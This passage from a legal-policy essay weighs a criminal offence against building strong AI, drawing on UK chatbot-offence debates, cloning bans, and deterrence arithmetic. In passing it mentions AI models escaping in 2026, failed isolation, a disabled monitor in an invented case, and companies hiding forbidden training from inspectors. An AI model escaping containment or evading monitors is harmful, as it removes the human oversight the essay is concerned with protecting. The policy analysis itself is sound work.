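Prosecutors would not have had to prove that the accused knew about or intended the content. Lord Clement-Jones, a supporter, called the amendments "strict offences" in the April debate. But defendants could have avoided conviction by proving that they had taken reasonable steps, including a written risk assessment, and had given users a way to report bad content. This standard is close to negligence, except that the defendant has to prove care instead of the prosecutor proving carelessness. A strong-AI offence could include the same defence, so that a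 developer who had looked properly for an ability and missed it would not be convicted.

Another defence protected people who tested a product to make sure it complied with the law or official guidance. It would have covered a company's own testers, but perhaps not an academic who built a dangerous chatbot to find out how it worked.

Lord Davies of Gower, a Conservative, asked in the March debate who would be liable. He suggested the software engineer, the employee who presses the "publish" button, the senior managers, the investors and the chief executive, and asked whether Apple would be guilty if its App Store listed the chatbot. Under the amendments, directors and managers would have shared a company's guilt if they had consented to the offence or connived at it. But the text did not define "create", so the offence could have covered a junior engineer. It might also have covered an app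 store, since listing an app arguably makes it available.

The Lords backed the proposal by 203 votes to 148 on 18 March, de Wolfe reported for the broadcaster LBC. MPs rejected it on 14 April (Figueiredo, *UK lawmakers back liability for tech execs, scale back AI chatbots proposal*, 2026). When it returned to the Lords two days later, the Home Office minister Lord Hanson objected that the offences risked being disproportionate and legally uncertain, could apply to people acting in good faith, and would be far less effective against overseas services (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The Lords then gave way by 121 votes to 115, according to UK Parliament.

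The bill became law on 29 April as the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, without the chatbot offences. The Act instead lets ministers extend the Online Safety Act to illegal AI-generated content and requires them to report on their progress by 31 December 2026.

The same law does criminalise some AI tools. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which did not take effect immediately, makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a program for creating images of child sexual abuse. Someone who possesses or supplies one has a defence if they prove they did not know, and had no reason to suspect, what it was. Another section covers *Purported intimate image generators*.

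Parliament probably found these offences easier to accept because they define the tool by its purpose. Neither a general chatbot nor a strong AI has a single purpose. The government's objections about uncertainty and good faith therefore apply at least as strongly to a strong-AI offence as they did to Kidron's.

Prosecutors in Florida are investigating whether OpenAI is criminally liable under existing law for information its system gave to a gunman at Florida State University, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026), a law firm's note that wrongly treats the Lords amendments as still pending in June. To convict the company as an accomplice under ordinary principles, prosecutors would have to show what people at OpenAI knew. Kidron's offences would have avoided this difficulty.

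### Who would be guilty

Lord Davies's list closely resembles the people in the invented case. The table assumes the broadest version of the offence.

| Person | Intention | Knowledge | Recklessness | Negligence | Strict liability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executive | Only after day 60, if the aim was to keep the new abilities | Guilty from day 60 | Guilty from day 60, or earlier if forecasts gave a warning | Guilty if the testing plans were poor | Guilty |
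| Engineer | Probably not guilty | Guilty from day 60, for continuing to work | Probably guilty from day 60 | Probably not guilty before day 60, since she found the problem | Guilty |
| Cloud provider | Not guilty | Not guilty unless somebody told it | Guilty only if it ignored a warning | Possibly guilty, if it asked nothing about so large a run | Guilty |
| Investor | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty only if the business plan revealed a serious risk | Probably not guilty | Guilty |
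| Academic | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty, if publishing a method counts as support |
| Customer | Guilty only if she wanted a strong AI that acted alone | Guilty only if she knew what the model could do | Possibly guilty, for removing the screen | Possibly guilty, for removing the screen | Guilty, like every other customer |

The engineer's position is the most troubling because the report in which she raised the alarm is also the best evidence that she knew. A colleague who noticed the same thing but wrote nothing down would be harder to convict, so the offence would discourage engineers from reporting. A statute would need a reporting scheme for companies, like the one in ControlAI's draft, and a defence for individuals who promptly report a forbidden ability and then work only on making the model safe or shutting it down.

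As the strict-liability column shows, combining strict liability with the broadest list of acts would make the academic and the spreadsheet user criminals alongside the chief executive. This is a good argument against the combination. If the offence covered only training and release, strict liability would still be harsh, but it would apply to people who could at least have decided not to go ahead.

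The company would be guilty if the chief executive was. English law used to attribute a guilty mind to a company mainly through the few people who were its "controlling mind and will". Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, a company commits any offence that a senior manager commits within the scope of their authority. Senior managers include people who play a significant role in managing a substantial part of the business, so the company could also be guilty if its head of training decided to finish the run.

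Section 250 still depends on finding one guilty manager. Suppose one team noticed the long projects, another noticed the disabled monitor, and neither told the other or the chief executive. For such cases, *The AI Criminal Mastermind* recommends an Australian approach in which courts infer a company's state of mind from its systems, policies and practices. A company with no procedure for passing on alarming test results could then be reckless even if none of its managers was.

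Huang explains that the prevailing view in China is that companies cannot commit crimes of negligence, though prosecutors can pursue the people who organised or carried out the harmful conduct. The Australian approach seems better suited to a large laboratory, because a court could fine the company for its bad systems and reserve prison for people who knew what the model could do and continued anyway.

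## Reproductive cloning as a precedent

No court has tried anyone for building strong AI, so supporters of the offence look for another technology that legislatures outlawed before anyone had used it. They usually choose reproductive cloning, which means creating a human embryo genetically identical to another person and bringing it to birth. Ye, Zhang and Li also use the comparison. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, few scientists object, and nobody has proved that a cloned child exists. If a ban on strong AI worked as well, the difficulties about evidence and fault would matter much less, because trials would be rare.

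The usual method of cloning is cell nuclear replacement. A scientist removes an egg's nucleus, which holds nearly all of its DNA, replaces it with the nucleus of a body cell from the individual to be copied, and stimulates the egg to divide. Researchers in Scotland made Dolly the sheep this way and announced her birth in 1997. To clone a person, a doctor would have to place the embryo in a woman's womb. In research cloning, scientists instead use the early embryo as a source of cells.

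### What the cloning laws forbid

| Country | Forbidden act | Maximum penalty | Cloning embryos for research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Implanting a cloned or gene-edited human embryo in a person or animal, or such an animal embryo in a person | 7 years | Outside the offence, but subject to guidelines |
| Japan | Transferring a cloned embryo to a human or animal womb | 10 years, a fine of 10 million yen, or both | Lawful if the scientist notifies the government and follows its guidelines |
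| Britain | Placing in a woman any embryo that is not of a permitted kind | 10 years, a fine, or both | Lawful with a licence |
| France | Any intervention meant to produce a child genetically identical to another person | 30 years and €7.5 million | A crime, with up to 7 years and €100,000 |
| Germany | Creating a cloned embryo, or transferring one to a woman | 5 years or a fine | Covered by the same offence |
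| United States | No federal ban | None | No federal ban, but limits on federal funding |

The Chinese, Japanese and British offences begin when somebody puts an embryo into a womb, while French and German law also covers laboratory work. China's offence, the newest, carries a maximum sentence of seven years, according to China Daily. The offence applies only in "serious" circumstances, which the statutory article creating it does not define. Sixth Tone's *Can China's New Criminal Law Deter the Next He Jiankui?* gives the wording in English.

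Japanese drafters needed a lot of text to forbid one simple act. Article 2 of the *Act on Regulation of Human Cloning Techniques* (Japanese Law Translation, 2000) defines 24 terms, which the drafters used to set out nine kinds of "specified embryo". Article 3 forbids anyone to transfer four of the nine to a womb. The four include a copy of an adult but not a copy made by splitting an early embryo, though a child born from the latter could also have a genetic double. Nudeshima (2001) noted at the time, in *Human Cloning Legislation in Japan*, that the ban did not cover every cloned embryo.

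The Japanese rules on research are more useful for AI. A scientist who wants to make any of the nine kinds must notify the science minister and wait up to 60 days, during which the minister can order changes to the plan. Skipping the notification or defying an order carries up to a year in prison. A scientist whose experiment produces a different kind of embryo by chance must report it promptly or dispose of it immediately. Magata suggested a duty to report AGI research, and this Act is a working example of such a duty. A parliamentary spokesman in CBS News' *Anti-Cloning Law Passed In Japan* said the Act was the first law in Japan to penalise a specific kind of research.

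France has by far the heaviest penalties. Article 214-2 of its Criminal Code sets 30 years in prison for an intervention "with the aim of creating a child genetically identical to another person", as translated in French Business Law's *Article L2163-1 of the French Public Health Code*. Donating cells for this purpose carries ten years, even if a French citizen or resident does it abroad, according to French Business Law's *Article L2163-2*. Joining a group that takes practical steps to prepare such a birth can mean life in prison, as the deputy Georges Fenech noted in the Assemblée nationale's *Question écrite n° 46147*, so a member of a group that fails risks a longer sentence than someone who clones a child alone.

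Germany outlawed human cloning in 1990, before Dolly the sheep was born. Section 6 of its *Act for Protection of Embryos* punishes anyone who artificially causes an embryo to develop with the same genetic information as another embryo, a fetus or a person, living or dead. It also punishes anyone who transfers such an embryo into a woman, or who attempts either act.

The United States has no federal ban on reproductive cloning, though nearly every politician who spoke on the subject opposed it. In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 to outlaw all human cloning, including cloning for research. The Senate never passed a ban, because some senators wanted to outlaw both reproductive and research cloning and others only reproductive cloning. The Food and Drug Administration says anyone who wants to clone a person needs its permission, and some states have their own bans.

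#### Two international texts

The Council of Europe adopted a protocol in 1998 that forbids any intervention seeking to create a human being genetically identical to another, living or dead. It binds only countries that ratify it. About two dozen have, but Britain and Germany never signed. The protocol lets each country decide what counts as a "human being", so a government can ratify it and still allow research on cloned embryos.

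In 2001, France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted on banning research cloning as well, and in November 2003 a committee voted by 80 to 79 to postpone the discussion. The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and in March 2005 adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on members to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Britain, China, France and Japan voted against it, although all of them opposed reproductive cloning.

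Congress and the UN failed to ban reproductive cloning for much the same reason. Almost everyone wanted to stop cloned births, but people who also wanted to stop cloning for research refused to support a narrower ban. Sanders and Casar took a similar risk when they combined a ban on superintelligence with a ban on its precursors. Given this history, Casar's idea of a "skinny bill" seems wiser, provided that someone can define what it would forbid.

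### A definition that science overtook

British law shows the risk of describing a technology too closely in a statute. Under the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990, anyone who created or used a human embryo outside the body needed a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. The Act defined an embryo as a live human embryo "where fertilisation is complete". This seemed harmless in 1990, but cell nuclear replacement, a cloning technique, involves no fertilisation.

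Politicians had been warned. A committee of MPs recommended a new definition in 1997, according to *Human Cloning* by Jones (2001), a colleague of committee members. The government instead relied on a barrister's advice that the courts would consider the Act's purpose as well as its words.

The 1990 Act did ban one form of cloning, which was replacing the nucleus of a cell taken from an embryo. Dolly's makers had used an unfertilised egg instead. Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords* treats the clause as proof that Parliament meant to ban human cloning altogether. The clause may be better evidence that banning a specific technique does not work for long, since scientists found another way to get the same result within a few years.

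In 2001 Bruno Quintavalle brought a case for the Pro-Life Alliance, a group that opposed all cloning of human embryos. He argued that the Act did not cover cloned embryos, so the regulator could not license anyone to make them. Winning would leave cloning unregulated, but it would also put pressure on Parliament to pass a new law. On 15 November Mr Justice Crane agreed, holding in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)* (2001) that the Act covered only embryos created by fertilisation. Anyone in Britain could now clone a human embryo and place it in a woman without breaking the Act.

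#### The emergency Act

The ruling alarmed ministers because Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, had announced that he wanted to clone a child. Eleven days after the ruling, the government brought a bill to the House of Lords, which passed it in one day. It became law on 4 December as the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001*. The only offence in the Act was placing in a woman a human embryo created by a method other than fertilisation, and the maximum sentence was ten years in prison. In England and Wales, a prosecution needed the consent of the Director of Public Prosecutions.

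The health minister, Lord Hunt, explained in Hansard's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc10-60* (2001) that the bill avoided the word "cloning" because it meant different things to different people in a fast-moving science. A court had only to ask how the embryo was created. A doctor needed a licence under the 1990 Act to implant an embryo created by fertilisation, and could not implant one created any other way. This was clever because the two Acts together covered every human embryo that a doctor might place in a woman, including those made by methods not yet invented.

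Baroness Knight, who wanted a wider ban, pointed out that the bill did not stop anyone from implanting a cloned human embryo in an animal or an artificial womb, or from exporting such an embryo to a clinic abroad. She also mocked Parliament for working so hard to stop one Italian.

Lord Brennan, a barrister, argued in Hansard's *HL Deb 26 November 2001 vol 629 cc106-30* (2001) that the law of attempts would cover a doctor who had the woman in the room and the equipment ready, but not one who was still making or storing the cloned embryos. He proposed an amendment under which anyone who created or kept such an embryo without a licence "shall be held to have intended" the offence. Lord Winston, a fertility specialist, objected that this would stop research. Lord Hunt pointed out that the High Court had just decided that the regulator had no power over cloned embryos, so it could no longer license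 them. The amendment would therefore have treated every scientist who made one for research as intending a cloned birth. Lord Brennan withdrew it.

Anyone drafting a strong-AI offence faces the same difficulty with training runs, and may be tempted to presume a bad intention so that the offence covers people who have none. The Lords refused to presume bad intentions in embryologists, even in an emergency.

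#### How the judges rescued the old definition

On 18 January 2002, in *Regina (Quintavalle) v Secretary of State for Health* (2002), the Court of Appeal reversed the ruling. The judges were willing to adopt a "strained" reading of the 1990 Act if the wording allowed it and it was plainly necessary to carry out Parliament's intention. The House of Lords, then the highest court, agreed in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003). It read the words about fertilisation as indicating when the law began to protect an embryo, not which embryos it protected. Lord Bingham mentioned an earlier judge's decision that a tape recording was a "document", since both exist to convey information.

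Judges closed the gap in the law after nine weeks, but they might not do the same for a strong-AI statute. Quintavalle's case concerned a regulator's powers, and no one was being prosecuted. Lord Brennan had reminded the House that criminal courts read statutes strictly and give the accused the benefit of any doubt. Even so, creating an embryo without a licence was a crime under the 1990 Act, so the judges' broad reading also widened a criminal offence. A scientist who had cloned an embryo in December 2001, relying on the High Court's ruling, would have had good reason to feel cheated.

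Parliament replaced the definition in the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008*. An embryo is now "a live human embryo", and the term includes an egg undergoing any process capable of producing one. Ministers can extend the definition by regulation as science develops, though not to anything containing non-human DNA. The Act also repealed the emergency law, which had specified what was forbidden. Doctors may now place in a woman only an embryo made from an egg and sperm with unaltered DNA. Ministers may make an exception to prevent serious mitochondrial disease, which mothers pass on through DNA outside the nucleus. They did so in 2015, and doctors in Newcastle reported in 2025 that eight babies had been born after the treatment.

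A list of what is permitted works well for regulating new techniques, because each one is forbidden until somebody approves it. It works for embryos because ordinary fertilisation provides a standard that everyone recognises and hardly anyone wants to abandon. AI has no equivalent standard, and developers change their methods every few months, so a list of permitted training methods would soon forbid ordinary work. A legislature could forbid unapproved systems above a certain size, but that would amount to a licensing law with a criminal penalty.

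Defining a crime by its result can also leave doubt. Germany's cloning offence depends on whether an embryo has the "same" genetic information as someone else. In a clone made the way Dolly was, about 0.01 to 0.02 per cent of the DNA lies outside the nucleus and comes from the egg donor. If "same" means identical, the clone is lawful under section 6. *Legal regulation of research cloning in Germany*, published by the German bioethics centre DRZE, explains that many lawyers read the word as "comparable" to avoid this result, but the dispute continues. The Bundestag asked for a report on the problem in March 1997, and the government delivered the *Bericht zur Frage eines gesetzgeberischen Handlungsbedarfs beim Embryonenschutzgesetz* (1998). Section 6 still contains the disputed word in lexmea's *Embryonenschutzgesetz*. The Council of Europe avoided the problem by counting only the genes in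 the nucleus.

These lawyers disagree about a difference of one or two parts in 10,000, in a field where everyone agrees on how to measure it. There is much more room to dispute whether an AI exceeds humans "across most domains".

### He Jiankui and the missing offence

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of the world's first gene-edited babies. His case did not involve cloning, but it is the closest any country has come to prosecuting a forbidden kind of human reproduction.

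According to Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019), He Jiankui's team recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV. The team forged an ethics certificate, edited embryos to try to make the children immune to the virus, and implanted them. Two women became pregnant and gave birth to three babies. On 30 December 2019, a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. It sentenced his co-defendants, Zhang Renli and Qin Jinzhou, to two years and a suspended term of 18 months respectively. All three had pleaded guilty.

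Prosecutors charged the three defendants with illegal medical practice, an offence for people who treat patients without being qualified as doctors. China already had guidelines against what He Jiankui did. They allowed scientists to keep research embryos for no more than 14 days and forbade them to implant genetically modified ones (Library of Congress, 2018). But breaking the guidelines was not itself a crime, so prosecutors used an existing offence that applied because the defendants lacked medical licences. The court found that they had "disrupted medical order" in pursuit of fame and gain.

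He Jiankui went to prison for practising medicine without a licence, although the gene editing was what shocked people. Chen Xingliang, a law professor at Peking University, told Xinhua that even qualified doctors must not break the rules. But if a fully qualified doctor had done the same thing, the central element of the offence, practising without a licence, would have been missing.

China's legislature added the new offence in December 2020, a year after the trial. It applies to everyone, including doctors, and covers cloned embryos as well as edited ones. Some Chinese scholars think the legislature was wrong to place it beside illegal medical practice. Li Fenjing, in *人类胚胎基因犯罪刑法规制的检讨与探索*, an article on crimes involving embryo genes, would punish only editing that has no medical purpose and seriously endangers society, and would create a separate crime of illegal experiments on human embryos.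 Ye, in *On the Legal Interest of Illegally Implanting Gene-Edited or Cloned Embryos*, finds it hard to say what interest the crime protects, because the legislature explained so little and no other country has had a case.

The government has continued to add milder rules. In 2024, Global Times reported on a guideline that forbids all clinical research on gene editing that children would inherit. According to BioEdge, He Jiankui has left prison and opened a new laboratory to work on gene therapies for diseases such as Duchenne muscular dystrophy. BioEdge also reported that China has long had difficulty enforcing its research rules.

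The Shenzhen prosecutors could charge He Jiankui because doctors need a licence. AI engineers do not need one, so a government that relied on existing crimes to deal with strong AI might have nothing to charge them with. This is a fair argument for legislating in advance, though a licensing requirement would fill the gap as well as a ban would.

The authorities also depended heavily on He Jiankui's own announcement. His team hid the work from the people who were supposed to supervise it, and the first two babies had been born before the scandal broke. A scientist who wants to be famous has to make his work public eventually, but a company that builds a strong AI can earn money from it without telling anyone what it is.

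### Comparing an embryo with a model

The most useful feature of the cloning offence is that it depends on a single act, implanting the embryo. This takes minutes, and the clinic knows who did it. A laboratory can then show whether the child is a clone by comparing two DNA samples. An AI system's abilities, by contrast, may grow gradually during training without any engineer deciding that they should.

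Embryology does have one gradual process, the growth of the embryo, and the law sets a limit on it by convention. Britain's 2008 Act ends research on embryos that mix human and animal material after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. The primitive streak is a line of cells that marks the beginning of the body's layout. The rule is easy to follow, though no great moral change happens on the fourteenth day. A limit on AI training could take the same form, requiring developers to stop at a certain amount of computing or at the first sign of a listed ability, whichever came first. A computing limit would need frequent revision, whereas the embryo limit has lasted for decades, partly because embryos develop no faster now than they did in 1990.

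Cloning and AI development also differ in what they produce. A cloned child would be one person, whose existence would not give anyone else the means to produce another, whereas a trained model is a file that thieves could copy in hours. The harm from a single breach of a cloning ban is therefore more limited than the harm from releasing a strong AI. However, a court can order a company to delete a model if no copies have escaped, while a decent legal system could only protect a cloned child.

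A cloned child would be harder to spot than people who make this comparison tend to suggest. A boy cloned from his father would look like his father, as many boys do, and nobody would test his DNA without a reason. Thousands of fertility clinics also have much of the equipment a cloner would need, whereas training a leading AI model takes an enormous data centre. In this respect a ban on strong AI would be easier to police than a ban on cloning, at least until the training is finished.

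The difference in profits weakens the precedent more. Hardly anyone stood to make money from cloned babies; the money was in cloning research. Nudeshima converted Japan's maximum fine into about $93,000, which might worry a fertility doctor but would mean nothing to a company that earns billions of dollars from AI. In the 2001 debates, Lord Alton said the prime minister valued the European biotechnology industry at some £70 billion. Baroness Blatch complained that shares in Geron, which had a large stake in the institute that made Dolly, rose by 7 per cent the day after the Lords approved wider embryo research. Parliament then banned reproductive cloning, which was unprofitable, but left the more promising research cloning legal. Japan had made a similar choice. Germany and France did outlaw research cloning, so a country can give up a possible industry on principle, but that industry offered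 only the hope of future treatments and had no product that their businesses used every day.

Moral agreement against cloning babies was unusually broad. Japan's upper house passed its ban by 229 votes to 11, and even Lord Hunt's fiercest critics in the Lords wanted a stronger bill. When the Raelians, a sect that believes aliens created humanity, claimed a cloned birth in December 2002, a report of France's Assemblée nationale described the moral indignation as universal. No government was paying scientists to clone children, whereas governments do pay for AI research, and many regard leadership in AI as a national goal. The debate about strong AI looks more like the one about research cloning, in which each side accused the other of sacrificing human lives. That debate led to a UN declaration that four of the five leading countries with cloning bans opposed or ignored.

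Finally, the reasons for the two bans differ. The case against cloning rested on safety and dignity. On safety, Baroness Blatch told the Lords that Dolly had taken 277 attempts, and nobody could justify putting women and babies through that. The evidence came from animals that had already died or been born deformed, whereas the evidence that a strong AI would escape human control is much less direct. On dignity, many people think it wrong to make a child as a copy of someone else even if the procedure is safe, so better science would not change their minds. Most supporters of a strong-AI offence object only to the danger. If engineers found a reliable way to control such a system, the main reason for the ban would disappear, so the statute ought to include a way to end the ban.

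Magata wants to protect the "autonomous existence of humankind", and French law provides the best precedent for protecting so broad an interest. In 2004 France classed reproductive cloning as a crime against the human species, because legislators thought it touched the foundations of civilisation. Unlike genocide, the French crime requires no hostile purpose. A doctor who clones a dead child out of pity for the parents is guilty, because the doctor meant to produce a genetically identical child. Magata needs a crime like this, which someone can commit by intending the forbidden act without wishing anyone harm. However, a French prosecutor must still prove that the doctor intended to produce a clone, whereas an AI company may produce a forbidden system while trying to build a better assistant.

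### A line between research and use

Most countries that allow research cloning rely on the fact that an embryo in a dish cannot become a child unless somebody implants it. Researchers can therefore create, study and destroy cloned embryos, and the law only has to ban implantation. Zhang and Li hoped to draw a similar line for brain-like AI.

Even for cloning, the line between research and reproduction is less secure than it looks. In 2013 scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos for the first time. They did not intend to clone a person, but anyone who did would have to solve the same early problems. Baroness Knight's solution was to ban the creation of cloned embryos for any purpose, which is roughly what Germany and France do. The objection is that such a ban gives up the medical benefits of research to prevent a crime that hardly anyone wants to commit.

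Research is much harder to separate from application in AI than in cloning, because engineers who train a model to study it have the same file that a company would sell. OpenAI was still testing the models that escaped in July 2026, so a rule that allowed research but banned application would have treated them as research until they were already on the internet.

The distinction between research and application fails completely when companies use AI to do AI research, because that work is both at once. It is also what most worries the sponsors of the 2026 bills. A laboratory could run thousands of copies of a strong AI continuously to design its successor, release nothing, and truthfully say that it had never left the research stage.

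A better equivalent of implantation would be connecting a system to the outside world. A statute could allow approved researchers to run a strong system on isolated computers but punish anyone who gave it access to the internet, outside customers or the company's own training programme. Like implantation, this is something a particular person does at a particular time. But isolation can fail by accident, as it did in several of the 2026 incidents, whereas someone has to implant an embryo. The statute would therefore have to impose a duty to keep the system isolated as well as ban connecting it.

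Two features of the embryo laws could help with the details of an AI law. One is Japan's rule on accidents, since an engineer who discovers an unexpected ability in a system needs the same choice between reporting the system and deleting it. The other is the cut-off date in Germany's Stem Cell Act. Since 2002, German scientists have been able to import only embryonic stem cells obtained before a fixed date, so that German research would not encourage the destruction of new embryos. A similar rule would let researchers study existing strong systems without giving anyone a reason to build more. But in 2008 the Bundestag moved the date from 1 January 2002 to 1 May 2007. AI researchers would probably ask for a later date every year, since old models soon stop resembling the ones that people are worried about.

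### Why no cloned child has appeared

Nearly 30 years after Dolly, no birth of a cloned human has been verified. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raelians, never let independent scientists test the girl it claimed to have cloned in 2002. Antinori and the American fertility specialist Panayiotis Zavos also made claims without providing evidence. A clone could have been born in secret, but a secret cloning industry is unlikely because its failures would have left many injured women and sick babies.

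Supporters of a strong-AI offence sometimes credit criminal law for the apparent absence of cloned humans. Other good explanations are that cloning primates is extremely difficult and that very few people want to clone themselves.

In 2018 researchers in Shanghai reported the first monkeys cloned by the method used to clone Dolly the sheep. They placed 79 embryos made from fetal cells in 21 surrogates and obtained two healthy babies. They also placed 181 embryos made from adult cells in 42 surrogates, but the two babies born died soon afterwards. Most people who wanted a human clone would want to copy someone already born, so the result with adult cells is the relevant one. At that rate, a doctor could implant cloned embryos in 42 women without producing a surviving child. Infertile couples can use donated eggs or sperm, which are far safer and satisfy nearly everyone who wants a baby.

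The United States has no federal crime of human cloning, a large private fertility industry and many rich eccentrics, but no verified human clone has been born there either. The comparison is imperfect because of the state bans and the Food and Drug Administration's position. Still, if the threat of prison were the main thing preventing cloned births, one would expect the first to occur in a country without that threat.

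The absence of verified births of human clones is only weak evidence that the bans work. Suppose that difficulty and low demand alone gave a 90 per cent chance of no verified birth by now, and that effective bans would have raised this to 98 per cent. Someone who began by thinking it equally likely that the bans were effective or useless should then put the chance that they are effective at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.90), or about 52 per cent, up from 50. Both inputs are guesses, but any pair that takes the technical difficulty seriously will give a similar answer.

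The laws may still have helped in ways that are hard to measure. A ban deters respectable scientists because working in the field would ruin their careers, and the technique improves slowly without them. Lord Winston made a related point in 2001 about Antinori, who would have needed British collaborators. Winston thought it unthinkable that any would agree, because they would have lost their licences to practise fertility treatment. He also said that, as far as he knew, no British embryo researcher had ever had a licence withdrawn, because they all stayed well within the rules. The cloning offence did not yet exist, and on his account the scientists obeyed because they valued their licences and reputations.

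Gene editing is a better test than cloning because it was easier and offered scientists more. In 2012, researchers showed that CRISPR could cut DNA at a chosen place. Within six years, He Jiankui had used it on human embryos and implanted them, despite Chinese guidelines and near-universal disapproval from other scientists. China had no specific criminal offence at the time, so the case does not prove that one would have failed. It does suggest that disapproval and guidelines deter scientists only while the work is hard to do and brings little reward. Strong AI is closer to gene editing than to cloning in both respects, since several companies are already near it and the first to succeed could expect far more than the fame He Jiankui hoped for.

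## Whether the offence would work better than licensing, fines or liability

A ban on strong AI would have to restrain companies that could earn billions by breaking it, which no cloning ban has had to do. Even the threat of 20 years in prison may not be enough. According to NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a research summary from the US Department of Justice, the likelihood of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. Short prison terms may deter, but making long terms longer has a very modest effect at best.

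One explanation is that offenders know little about the penalties for particular crimes. This hardly applies to a chief executive with a legal department, so research on companies is a better guide. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined the results of 58 studies of corporate crime. Regulation was the only single measure that significantly reduced offending by companies, and it did not do so in every kind of study. Combinations of measures reduced offending more consistently, among both companies and individuals. But governments hardly ever dissolve large companies, so this research is little help in judging dissolution, the harshest penalty in the American bill.

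### What a company would risk

A company that cared only about money would break the law whenever the expected gain was larger than the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the penalty. Suppose a company has revenue of $60 billion a year, and a forbidden model would bring it an extra $40 billion in profit before competitors caught up. *Profitable Misconduct, Corporate Governance, and Law Enforcement* (Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer, 2025) cites an estimate that only a third of frauds at large listed companies are detected. An AI project might be easier or harder to hide than a fraud, but a third will do as a starting point.

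The fines below are the maximum for one violation of California's frontier AI law, for a banned practice under the EU's AI Act, and for developing a superintelligence under ControlAI's draft.

| Penalty | Cost to the company | Expected cost, if the chance of getting caught is one in three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's fine | $1 million | $0.3 million |
| EU fine, 7% of worldwide turnover | $4.2 billion | $1.4 billion |
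| British draft, 10% of worldwide turnover | $6 billion | $2 billion |
| Dissolution of a company worth $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $333 billion |

None of the fines comes close to outweighing $40 billion. A fine would have to reach $120 billion, two years' revenue, or about $44 billion even if the authorities caught nine offenders in ten. Investors seem to make a similar calculation, as Coffee (2022) observes in *Crime and the Corporation* that even record fines seldom affect a company's share price.

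Dissolution would take everything the company owns, not just a share of one year's revenue. Building the forbidden model stops being worth the risk once the chance of dissolution passes 4 per cent. But the company has to believe the threat. Admati and her co-authors point out that authorities may hold back from severe penalties for fear of hurting innocent people, and that politicians protect important companies. If the government dissolved only one in ten of the companies it caught, the expected cost would fall to $33 billion and the offence would be profitable again. The threat would also do little to deter a new company worth $2 billion that hopes to be worth $100 billion, since its shareholders can lose only what they have put in.

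### What an employee would risk

An engineer might be offered a bonus of $2.5 million for completing the forbidden model. If she would pay $3 million to avoid a first year in prison, and gives each later year 10 per cent less weight than the one before because it is further off, she would pay about $19.5 million to avoid 10 years in prison and about $26.4 million to avoid 20.

Getting caught does not always mean prison. Buell (2024), in *The Limits of Individual Prosecutions in Deterring Corporate Fraud*, examined 60 criminal cases over mortgage securities and the rigging of interest and exchange rates, which produced only 13 prison sentences. If a strong-AI offence did no better, a one-in-three chance of getting caught would mean about a 7 per cent chance of prison. The engineer's expected cost would be:

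- $1.4 million, if the sentence is ten years;
- $1.9 million, if the sentence is 20 years;
- $2.8 million, if the sentence is ten years but the chance of getting caught doubles.

Only the last outweighs her bonus. The sums are invented, but they show one way in which certainty can matter more than severity.

Personal liability also affects people whom a corporate fine doesn't. Admati and her colleagues warn that companies can cancel much of this effect by paying managers more, covering their fines or buying them insurance. Paying 200 engineers an extra $500,000 each would cost $100 million, a tiny part of the expected profit. But a company can't serve an employee's prison sentence, and many people wouldn't accept a serious risk of prison for any amount of money.

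Most of the failures in Buell's cases came when prosecutors could not win convictions or keep them. The defendants had worked in lawful businesses, and prosecutors usually had to start with junior staff, whose messages and actions were the clearest proof. Jurors were open to the argument that these people were just doing their jobs or taking the blame for their managers. An engineer who kept a training run going on the chief executive's orders could make the same argument.

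Some developers would be hard to deter with any criminal sentence. A person may accept the risk of prison if they believe their own strong AI will save humanity from a worse one, or if they expect it to make its owner too powerful for any court to punish.

### Finding a forbidden project

Since so much depends on the chance of getting caught, the authorities need good ways to detect the offence. Large training runs use equipment that only a few companies can make. *Keep the Future Human* proposes standard reports of the computing used to train and run AI, and technical ways to verify them, some built into the chips. With these measures and the sales registers in ControlAI's draft, inspectors would know who has large numbers of chips and where they are.

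Electricity use is another clue, since 10,000 chips and their cooling need perhaps 15 megawatts, about as much as 12,000 American homes. But neither a sales register nor an electricity bill shows what the chips are doing. A company that runs a million chips for its customers could divert 10,000 of them, or 1 per cent, to a secret project without changing either much. To detect this, inspectors would need access to the company's own records of each job, or chips that keep records the owner cannot alter.

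Insiders could reveal what the chips are for. If 200 people know about a project and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. With five people, the chance is about 5 per cent. The real chance for a large team may be lower because colleagues influence one another. Even so, a law that protects and rewards informants should work better against a big laboratory than a small one. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees signs that two-thirds of Congress might support mandatory incident reports and protection for whistle-blowers at AI companies.

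Outside evaluators working in the laboratories could also help. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz praises Anthropic and OpenAI for agreeing to let them in, but says the companies have not given them the full access employees have, partly to protect trade secrets. The law could require that access.

Governments could also encourage companies to report themselves by offering lower penalties. But Admati and her colleagues show with a mathematical model that this can increase the total harm, because it makes misconduct more profitable while it lasts. Their result counts against a generous amnesty for AI companies. It has less force if a company that reports an accidental breach must delete the AI model and give up what it earned from it, because the company then keeps no profit from the breach.

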